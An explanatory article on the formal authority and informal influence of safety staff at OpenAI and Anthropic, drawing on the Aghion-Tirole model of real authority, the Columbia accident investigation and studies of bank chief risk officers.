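# Formal authority and informal influence of safety staff in AI companies

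## What are formal authority and informal influence in an AI company?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, employ staff to work out how dangerous a new AI model could be and to reduce the danger before customers can use it. Both companies earn money from their models, and they compete with each other and with firms such as Google to release better ones sooner. Safety staff therefore often ask for things that slow the company down, such as another round of tests or a later release date. Whether the company agrees depends partly on the rights it has given them in writing and partly on whether the people in charge listen.

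Someone has formal authority when a policy, charter or contract gives them the right to make or block a decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the chief executive and an executive called the responsible scaling officer must both approve the company's regular assessment of its models' risks.

Informal influence is the ability to change a decision that someone else has the right to make. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI have no right to stop a release, but on this account their warnings persuaded the company's leaders, who do.

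The right to decide (formal authority) and effective control over the outcome (real authority) can belong to different people. If a chief executive signs whatever the testing team recommends, the chief executive has formal authority and the testing team has real authority. A right can also go unused. A channel is ceremonial if it has had chances to change decisions but is not known to have changed any.

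Most of the formal rights come from a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they require. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give real help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI may not release such a model without safeguards against that use.

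The companies wrote these rules voluntarily. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements, but the company still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

### One model's path to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out what should happen if a model the company has trained turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems.

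Evaluation staff first run automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The staff use a variant of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how a reader interprets the scores, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of senior staff from across the company. The evaluators inform and advise but cannot hold the model back, although everyone later in the process depends on what they chose to measure and how they wrote it up.

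The SAG then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It doesn't have to follow the scores, because OpenAI allows "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If the evidence is thin, the group can call for a deeper investigation, which might take human experts or outside testers weeks. If it concludes that the model has reached the level OpenAI calls High, staff must also prepare a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. After reading the report, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. These are only recommendations, but a request for more evidence can take up time whatever the final decision is.

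OpenAI's leadership, under chief executive Sam Altman, decides whether to release a model. Leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so it can release a model against the group's advice or hold back one the group has cleared.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, is the first body on the path that can stop the chief executive. The Decoder reported that senior managers brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases and that the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until its concerns are met.

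The path ends with the people who decide who governs the company. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Fortune (2025) described it as "technically under the control" of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on that of the business, whose meetings he may attend as an observer. Control over board seats is poorly suited to settling a single release, because the people who hold it can change who makes future decisions but do not read test results or pick launch dates.

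OpenAI's rules apply earlier, during development, to more dangerous models. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

Anthropic's own experts draft a Risk Report, which covers its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally, and colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body without equity in Anthropic that can elect a majority of its directors, learn of the decision afterwards. However, both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead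 relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already impose much of the risk.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so it can release a new model to the public between reports. The responsible scaling officer is responsible for approving relevant release decisions, but the board does not routinely vote on them. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have required board approval for models above a certain capability level with relatively little burden.

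On paper, Anthropic gives the executive in charge of its safety framework a share in the decision, while OpenAI gives its internal safety group the right to advise and a board committee the power to stop a release.

### The people who do the work

Few safety staff hold any of these rights. Kolter, who also heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, described the workforce in May 2026 when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that about 200 people work on safety at the company, and listed the teams Kolter named. Their work falls into four main kinds:

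- Evaluation staff measure what a model can do. At OpenAI this work fell to the safety systems team and to the preparedness team, which dealt with the Preparedness Framework.
- Safeguards staff build the guardrails that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. This is also the job of the safety systems team.
- Alignment researchers work on training methods that make a model act in line with human values.
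- Policy staff write the rules for how a model should behave, which OpenAI publishes as its Model Spec.

Kolter also mentioned teams that carry out investigations. The first two kinds of staff are closest to a release decision because they supply the evidence for the two reports that the SAG reads. Alignment researchers and policy staff mostly act earlier, on how the company trains the model, and their successes may never show up as a dispute over a launch.

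People outside the safety teams also take part in safety review. OpenAI advertised for a *Program Manager, Safety* to "streamline" its review by drawing together input from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. The program manager has no veto but influences what reaches the decision-makers and when.

The figure of 200 is a head count and a poor measure of power. The teams also change. When Kolter was asked about the superalignment and AGI readiness teams, which OpenAI had already dissolved, he said that other teams were doing some of that research. After the testimony, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that OpenAI had moved the work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the preparedness team.

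### Four tests of whether a channel changed a decision

When a model is delayed after safety staff give a warning, the delay may have another cause, such as a software fault or a shortage of computing power. Attributing the delay to the warning first requires evidence that the company would otherwise have acted differently. Good evidence would be a launch date that managers had already set, or a decision that they reversed after the safety staff stepped in.

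The second test is whether the change delayed the company's work or cost it money. Leaders can easily accept advice that does neither, so their acceptance reveals little about who holds power. The test picks out cases in which the business had a reason to want something other than what safety staff wanted. It misses some useful changes. OpenAI wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so a group that did its job well could make many changes that barely affected the schedule.

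It also matters whether a record ties the change to the channel. Sworn testimony and dated internal documents are the best evidence. A company's public statement is weaker, but still useful if it names the rule or body responsible. For example, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra, said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and slowed development as its Preparedness Framework required. This links the slowdown to a written rule, based on OpenAI's own account.

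The last test, whether someone could have overruled the change, helps distinguish formal authority from informal influence. If the SAG recommends a delay and the chief executive agrees, the group has exercised influence, however decisive its advice was, because the chief executive could have refused. If a board committee orders the delay and the chief executive has to comply, the committee has exercised formal authority. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a chief executive who rejects a written recommendation may have to defend the choice to the committee that oversees it, which gives the advice some extra weight.

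Kolter testified that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". This is good evidence because he was under oath, he named the channel the committee used, and delaying a model loses the company time. On its own, though, it does not show whether managers would have waited anyway. The word "requested" also leaves unclear whether they could have refused.

### Gaps in the public record

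Successful persuasion inside a company leaves little trace. If an evaluator convinces a manager over lunch that a feature needs another month, the plan changes and there may be nothing to publish. Even the formal process is largely private. OpenAI keeps an internal record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and may redact or summarise what it releases. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version. Internal comments on a draft go to the executives, the board and the trust, but Anthropic has not promised to publish them.

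Lawsuits sometimes make private exchanges public. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes the deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. There may be many other exchanges, including ones that safety staff won, that no court has had reason to examine, so the lack of a public case does not show whether safety staff had influence.

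The cases that become public are a biased sample, because companies publicise their restraint. OpenAI itself announced the Astra slowdown in August 2026. When it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which CBS News turned into the headline *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Such announcements can be true, but a company earns credit with customers and regulators for reporting a delay and has no incentive to report that its leaders heard an objection and launched on schedule.

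Former employees' accounts skew the record the other way, toward arguments that safety staff lost. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026 and warned publicly of the risks. That October, former insiders, including the researcher Jacob Coxon, told the New York City Council that people could lose control of AI. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) contrasted their warnings with the answers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which could not say how large the risk was. People who lose an argument have more reason to leave and can talk more freely once they do, while those who win are probably still at the company and not discussing it publicly.

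Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Current employees still have reasons to be careful, some of them financial. Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI as a safety researcher and is now its chief futurist, also testified at the Musk trial. Lopatto and Field noted that he held millions of dollars in OpenAI shares and had already sold more than $10 million worth.

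## How can risk staff without a veto determine a decision?

People who have no right to block a decision can still determine it if the person in charge knows too little to disagree with them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this situation mathematically. The model gives a simple formula for how often an adviser's recommendation decides the outcome, and it helps explain why a boss who checks everything may get worse advice.

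### The adviser's share of decisions

In the model, a principal, such as a chief executive, has formal authority, and an agent, such as a division manager, investigates the options and recommends one. They face at least three possible projects, which look the same until someone studies them. Each project would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as better career prospects or an easier workload. Some projects are so bad that a person who hasn't studied them would rather do nothing than pick one at random. Doing nothing is worth zero to both.

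The principal finds out what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. The outcome depends on who knows what:

- If the principal knows, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. This happens with probability E.
- If only the agent knows, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because she expects it to be better than nothing. This happens with probability (1 − E)e.
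- If neither knows, they do nothing. This happens with probability (1 − E)(1 − e).

An adviser has real authority when he knows enough to judge a project and the chief executive doesn't. If she can judge a share E of projects and he can judge a share e, this happens in (1 − E)e of cases. Suppose she can judge 20% of projects and he can judge 70%. His recommendation then decides 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of cases. If she frees up time and can judge 60% of projects herself, his share falls to 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

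The principal approves the agent's recommendations only because their interests overlap. Aghion and Tirole call this overlap congruence and measure it with two numbers, α and β, each above zero and at most one. When the agent's favourite project goes ahead, the principal gets on average a share α of the profit her own favourite would have brought. When the principal's favourite goes ahead, the agent gets on average a share β of the benefit his own would have brought him.

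In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that the chief executive and her adviser prefer the same one. If α is 0.75, a well-informed chief executive would have made the same choice as her adviser in 42 of the 56 cases per hundred that he decides. In the other 14, she would have chosen differently. An adviser can therefore decide most cases but rarely change the choice that a well-informed chief executive would have made.

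### Why frequent overruling weakens advice

Studying projects takes effort, and the agent's effort pays off only when the principal doesn't already know the answer. If E is the probability that the principal knows and b is the agent's benefit from getting his favourite project, the agent keeps working until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b. As E rises, his expected reward shrinks and he does less.

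The 28% figure does not include this effect because it holds the adviser's effort fixed. If his costs instead rise with the square of his effort, a common simplification in economics, his chance of being able to judge a project is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the chief executive's chance. It therefore halves from 70% to 35% when E rises from 20% to 60%.

| | Chief executive decides | Adviser decides | Neither knows, nothing happens |
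|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.7 | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| E = 0.6, e still 0.7 | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| E = 0.6, e falls to 0.35 | 60% | 14% | 26% |

The extra attention still helps her. With α at 0.75, her average profit rises from 62% to about 71% of the most she could earn. The average would have reached 81% if the adviser had kept up his effort. She also has to weigh the gain against the time she spends.

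This result applies to people who look for something that nobody knows yet. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with the monitoring of known offences such as embezzlement, where more checking makes people behave better. Safety staff do both kinds of work. They may run a fixed list of tests more carefully under supervision, but give up hunting for unknown dangers if their findings never affect anything. A researcher who cares about the danger for its own sake might keep looking anyway, but the model does not include that motive.

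A principal can keep the formal right to decide and still leave the agent with a lot of real authority. A principal who oversees many people has less time for each of them. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run firm overloads its managers somewhat, because a busy manager can credibly promise not to interfere. A patient principal can also build a reputation for overruling people only on matters that are important to her, which gives her staff a reason to work hard on everything else. This reputation is unlikely to give safety staff much authority over a major launch, because few decisions are more important to a chief executive.

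Giving the agent the formal right to decide would encourage him to work harder, since nobody could overrule him, but the principal would lose control even when she knows better. The right to decide also affects whether the agent shares information. Without that right, an agent who already has information that would help the principal investigate will share it only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.7, he needs to expect more than 70% of his maximum benefit when she gets her way. An adviser who expects less than that from his boss does better by keeping quiet. In the basic model, an agent who holds the formal right never loses by sharing.

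### When ignorance leads to a launch

In Aghion and Tirole's model, ignorance leads to inaction. At AI companies, it often leads to a launch, because engineers have finished an AI model, managers have picked a date, and the release will go ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it. The version below, which is not Aghion and Tirole's, changes the default from doing nothing to launching, and its numbers are only illustrative.

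Suppose that 10 out of every 100 new AI models have a serious flaw. As before, the chief executive has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw and the safety team has a 70% chance. On average, she catches 2 of the 10, the team catches 5.6 of the other 8, and the remaining 2.4 are released with undetected flaws. The team's advice now decides at most 5.6 cases in 100, compared with 56 in the original calculation, because the team affects a launch only when it finds a flaw.

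Even the 5.6 depends on the chief executive believing the warnings. In the original model she approves a recommendation because the alternative is nothing, but here acting on a warning means giving up a launch she wants. Suppose a delay costs the company $20 million and gives it time to fix a flaw that would otherwise cost it $100 million. The delay is worth it to the company if the warning has more than a 20% chance of being right. If the company would pay only $25 million of the damage and the public would bear the rest, that chance has to be more than 80%.

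Evidence she can check herself makes that level easier to reach. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other person can verify at once, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. The distinction matters little in most of their model, because the principal approves the agent's proposal either way, but it matters much more to a safety team asking for a costly delay.

A written rule can restore the original default. Aghion and Tirole mention a variant in which the uninformed principal refuses to approve any project until the agent has supplied information that rules out the harmful one. OpenAI's Safeguards Report has a similar effect. The launch of a High-level model has to wait for the report, which gives influence to the people who write it. In OpenAI's account of the Astra slowdown, missing knowledge also counted against going ahead.

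Product staff are advisers too. They propose the launch, and a chief executive with no time to look into it may simply approve it. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less when a decision is urgent, because each day of checking leaves less time before a better product reaches the market. Urgency therefore gives more real authority to whoever made the proposal, which in a race to release a new model is unlikely to be the safety team.

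### The Columbia accident

A default in favour of going ahead contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers did not know how bad the damage was. They tried three times to get military images of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue them. Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

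The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains how the engineers' concern got lost. They requested images through their own engineering department instead of through the mission managers, who took the request for a technical wish and not an urgent need. The managers wanted to know whether the images were mandatory. To prove that they were, the engineers would have had to show that the damage was dangerous, which they needed the images to find out. They were having to prove that the flight was unsafe, although NASA normally expected its engineers to prove that a flight was safe.

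In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent can always learn more by working harder, but the Columbia engineers couldn't because their managers controlled access to the evidence. Evaluation staff in an AI company are in a similar position if leaders decide how much computing power and time they get for testing, or which version of a model they can use. A chief executive can then weaken the staff's advice by restricting their tests, without overruling it.

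NASA also had specialist safety staff, who attended the meetings at which managers discussed the foam but accepted the analysis without challenging it. A presidential commission had already criticised NASA's "silent safety" system after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, saying that it lacked resources, staff, independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but found that the decisions of the shuttle's managers and engineers had been "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic in nature".

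The board recommended moving some decisions out of the shuttle programme to an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick. The news site Spaceflight Now published the authority's proposed duties. It would set the technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies, so a manager could no longer dismiss a foam strike as routine, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

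Under this plan, engineers would no longer have to persuade the people responsible for the schedule. The accident is good evidence that the old arrangement could fail, but it can't show how often managers had been right to dismiss other warnings. The board's recommendation also doesn't establish that an independent authority would have asked for the images.

### Do stronger risk officers make banks safer?

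Banks offer a better test of whether rank and independence help, because there are many of them and they publish their results. Since the 1990s, most large American banks have appointed a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the whole company. The job resembles that of a safety executive in an AI company. The officer is supposed to restrain traders and senior managers, who earn more if they take risks that usually pay off.

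Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed banking groups that held 78% of the assets in the American banking system. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combines six measures:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
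- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measured danger by tail risk, a bank's average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across the sample it was 4.7%. Banks with a risk management score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between banks, had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, which would reduce the average loss on those days from 4.7% to 4.4%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the same increase in score went with 13.2% lower tail risk, which would reduce the loss to 4.1%.

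The differences were larger during the financial crisis. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and their return on assets was higher by 89% of the crisis average. Ellul and Yerramilli caution against relying heavily on the size of these effects, which come from simple comparisons between banks in two unusual years. They found no link between the score and share price returns in ordinary years, so shareholders had little visible reason to value a strong risk officer before a crisis.

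Whom the risk officer reports to may also matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied banks' share price returns between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than other banks. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, returns were about 28 points lower. Having the officer on the executive board made no clear difference.

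These numbers come from very few banks. Aebi and colleagues could get details of reporting lines for only 85 of the 372 banks in their full sample. Seven of those had an officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks could have a large effect on the result.

Aebi and colleagues found something similar about committees. Banks with a separate risk committee had returns about 31 percentage points lower in the crisis, but each meeting the committee held in a year was associated with a return almost 5 points higher. On these estimates, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year to offset the lower return. Setting up a committee is unlikely to harm a bank, so a more plausible explanation is that some banks had committees that existed mainly on paper.

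Neither study can show that the risk officer caused the better results. A bank's cautious culture may lead it both to take fewer risks and to appoint a powerful risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that had suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years and did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

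Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the effect of risk management from that of a bank's culture. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any part of its culture that stays the same. They also used changes at other banks of similar size to predict how a bank's own risk management would change. Stronger risk management was still linked with lower risk. They concluded that shifts in a bank's appetite for risk could not be the whole explanation, although they thought it very difficult to separate those shifts from the effect of risk management. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable method.

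The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a more direct test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that had to make these changes with banks that already met the requirements. The committees had no effect on risk, and there was weak evidence that the new officers increased it.

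They also compared banks just above and just below the size limits and again found no effect. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) later said that too few banks were near the $50 billion limit to run this comparison for risk officers, so it is weak evidence about them.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks made more use of risky derivatives after hiring a risk officer (cited in Balasubramanyan et al.). They attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take risks afterwards. Managers may also take more risk because they assume the officer will catch any serious mistake. The same could happen at an AI company if its leaders worried less because they had a safety team.

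The results are consistent if a risk officer's title matters less than the power that comes with it. Dodd-Frank required banks to have a risk officer, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli measured the officer's rank and pay and the board's attention to risk. The law also said the officer should report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether this happened. Their study therefore tested whether having a risk officer reduces risk, but not whether a well-paid officer with real access to the board does.

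Risk staff can gain influence from sources other than rank and reporting lines. *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) reports a five-year study of two British banks. It examines the personal connections that risk managers made with decision makers, and how risk managers adopted, used and reworked tools, which it calls toolmaking. In its account, experts inside a company compete for managers' attention, and tools can help them win it.

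Once managers use a tool such as a scorecard or a regular report to run their business, they see its risks in terms that the risk staff chose, even when no risk manager is in the room. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a good tool can turn a hunch into hard information. It can also reduce the risk manager's real authority, because a chief executive who can read the scorecard herself needs less advice. A study of two banks is too small to show how common this kind of influence is, but following people for years can reveal practices that never appear in the annual reports used in the statistical work.

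### How AI companies differ

Bank risk officers have the backing of an outside regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* describes how Dodd-Frank strengthened the Federal Reserve's regulation of large banks. A risk officer who says a trade breaks the rules is also warning the chief executive of trouble with the Fed, and some of the officer's influence may come from that threat. Safety staff in AI companies mostly invoke rules that their own employer wrote and can rewrite, and the laws that now build on those rules are recent. A reporting line to the board might therefore achieve less in an AI company than it seems to have achieved in banks, but it might also matter more because safety staff have less outside pressure to rely on.

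Banks also have settled ways of measuring some of their risks. In 2006, international rules required a bank's core capital to be at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, so a risk officer could point to a figure that colleagues and regulators would recognise. AI companies have no agreed measure of how much a model helps someone who wants to build a weapon, so more of their safety staff's advice is soft information, and whether leaders act on it depends more on how much they trust the person giving it.

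NASA's experience is a reason not to expect too much of written standards. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris from the fuel tank to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off the tank on earlier flights and managers had come to accept this. NASA ran the shuttle programme itself and no outside regulator could ground it, so NASA resembles an AI company more than a bank does. However, NASA had no competitor about to launch its own shuttle.

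AI companies also lack the record of losses needed for a comparison like Ellul and Yerramilli's. A bank has a share price for every trading day, including bad days. The disasters that AI safety staff most want to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a company with weak safety staff could look as safe as one with strong safety staff for years.

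## What may responsible scaling officers and safety advisory groups decide?

On paper, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer can block a release by withholding approval, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. Google DeepMind has councils that approve safety plans, but Google has published little about how they work.

### The officer's powers before 2026

Anthropic defined the responsible scaling officer's role most precisely in version 2 of the RSP, which applied from October 2024 to February 2026. Under the last revision of that version, staff who wanted to release a more capable model with the existing safeguards had to show that the model was still well short of the capability thresholds.

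A full round of testing began when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. This meant either six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The officer could also order full testing of a model that met neither condition. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the officer could limit further training until stronger safeguards were ready.

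Staff put their evidence that a model was below a capability threshold into a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether it was convincing. If it was, the model kept the standard safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). If it wasn't, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and move to ASL-3, which adds protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Staff then described the new safeguards in a second report, and the same two people decided whether those safeguards met the ASL-3 standard.

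If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard immediately, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer could approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those weren't enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, if the weakness was in security, delete its weights. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until it could protect the weights. An officer who thought the safeguards were too weak could therefore point to a written consequence, which is harder to dismiss than a general worry about risk.

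Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer had to send their decision and the evidence for it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company acted on the decision. The directors did not routinely vote, but they saw the material in time to object.

### The officer's powers now

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still decide together, but the decision is broader. They are to judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide on any development or release plans that follow from it. The Risk Report they approve must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks.

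The question of whether a model's benefits to the world outweigh its risks is much more open to opinion than whether safeguards meet a written standard, which is at least partly a question of fact. The officer now has wider grounds for refusing approval, but less evidence to cite if the chief executive disagrees. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do, so in most circumstances a finding of high risk no longer automatically leads to a halt.

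Anthropic no longer has to share the decision with the board and the trust before acting on it. The policy text no longer includes the officer's own powers to order full testing and to limit further training. Anthropic no longer describes the officer as responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk", only for carrying out the policy.

Many of the officer's other duties are the same. The officer checks that major contracts fit the policy, makes sure the safety work has enough resources, handles reports of rule-breaking and interprets the policy where it is unclear. The power to interpret can be substantial because many of the terms that trigger a duty, such as "significantly more capable", have no numerical definition. Version 2 was more ambiguous about who held this power. Under a footnote, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive where the text was unintentionally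 unclear, but the footnote did not specify whose judgement would prevail if they disagreed.

The officer has also gained one power to act alone. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and its public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions meet this standard. The officer could therefore trigger an outside review against the chief executive's wishes, but only once Anthropic had concluded that the model could automate AI research.

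Anthropic has no written procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. The policy seems to require both to agree, which gives the officer a formal veto. However, it does not specify the officer's term or who can appoint or dismiss them. The veto is weaker if the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses to approve a report.

### A founder in the post

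In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would become responsible scaling officer. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy does not require the officer to be a founder or bar the officer from holding another job.

A founder has the rank that seemed to matter in the bank studies. Kaplan also knows how the company trains its models. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he can judge many questions for himself, so he is less likely to approve a report simply because he can't follow it. A chief executive would find it awkward to dismiss a co-founder for refusing to approve a release.

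A responsible scaling officer who is also chief science officer has a conflict of interest, because the same person helps make the company's models more capable and decides whether they have become too dangerous. The Columbia investigators wanted to separate tasks like these when they recommended an authority outside the shuttle programme. If the officer is a founder, their wealth is tied to the company's success too. A full-time scientific job also leaves less time for checking other people's risk assessments.

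How much this conflict matters depends on where the pressure to launch comes from. A founder with scientific standing is well placed to resist sales staff who want to launch a model over researchers' objections. But because he is one of the researchers, he is a poor check on them if they are too optimistic about a model they have built.

Anthropic has partly guarded against this. Under version 3.4, staff who think the company has broken the policy must be able to raise it with at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. These channels help with breaches of the rules, but they do little about an officer who follows every procedure and makes an overconfident judgement.

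### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI created the SAG with the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The current rules for the group come from OpenAI's April 2025 version.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews releases for the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. It also considers the danger that other companies' models already pose and how well those companies protect them.

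The chair makes any final decisions for the group, so the members do not have to agree or even vote. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. Rotation can bring in people who notice things their predecessors missed, but members who want their terms renewed depend on the goodwill of the people they advise.

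OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations to leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept any remaining risk and can also make decisions without the SAG's participation. OpenAI states explicitly that the SAG has no power to "filibuster", so its requests for more tests can delay a launch only as long as leadership is willing to wait.

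The SAG does make a few decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and determine what the evaluators look for. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This could matter because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report, and staff might never formally ask whether it is dangerous. Leadership has the right to act without the group, so it is uncertain whether this authority would survive a serious dispute.

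OpenAI and Anthropic also handle competition differently. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Leadership makes this decision through the ordinary process, with advice from the SAG. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must also approve this kind of argument.

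The framework does not name the SAG's members or give their number, so an outsider cannot tell whether it consists mostly of safety specialists or of executives responsible for product launches. This makes it hard to know how much weight to give a unanimous recommendation.

### Have later documents changed the SAG's role?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document for regulators, leaves the group's role much the same. The company commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release.

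The new document could still give the SAG's advice more weight. California law requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a chief executive who rejected the group's advice would have to approve a written justification that a regulator might later ask about. The phrase "as available and appropriate" limits this effect, because OpenAI could argue that a particular decision did not need the group's advice.

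The document also allows several bodies and executives to propose changes to it, including the SAG, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. OpenAI's legal staff oversee the process and decide which changes the document needs.

A larger revision may follow. In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, after finding that its Astra model might have reached that level. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold, so it had to handle its first Critical model under rules it had expected to update by then.

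### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

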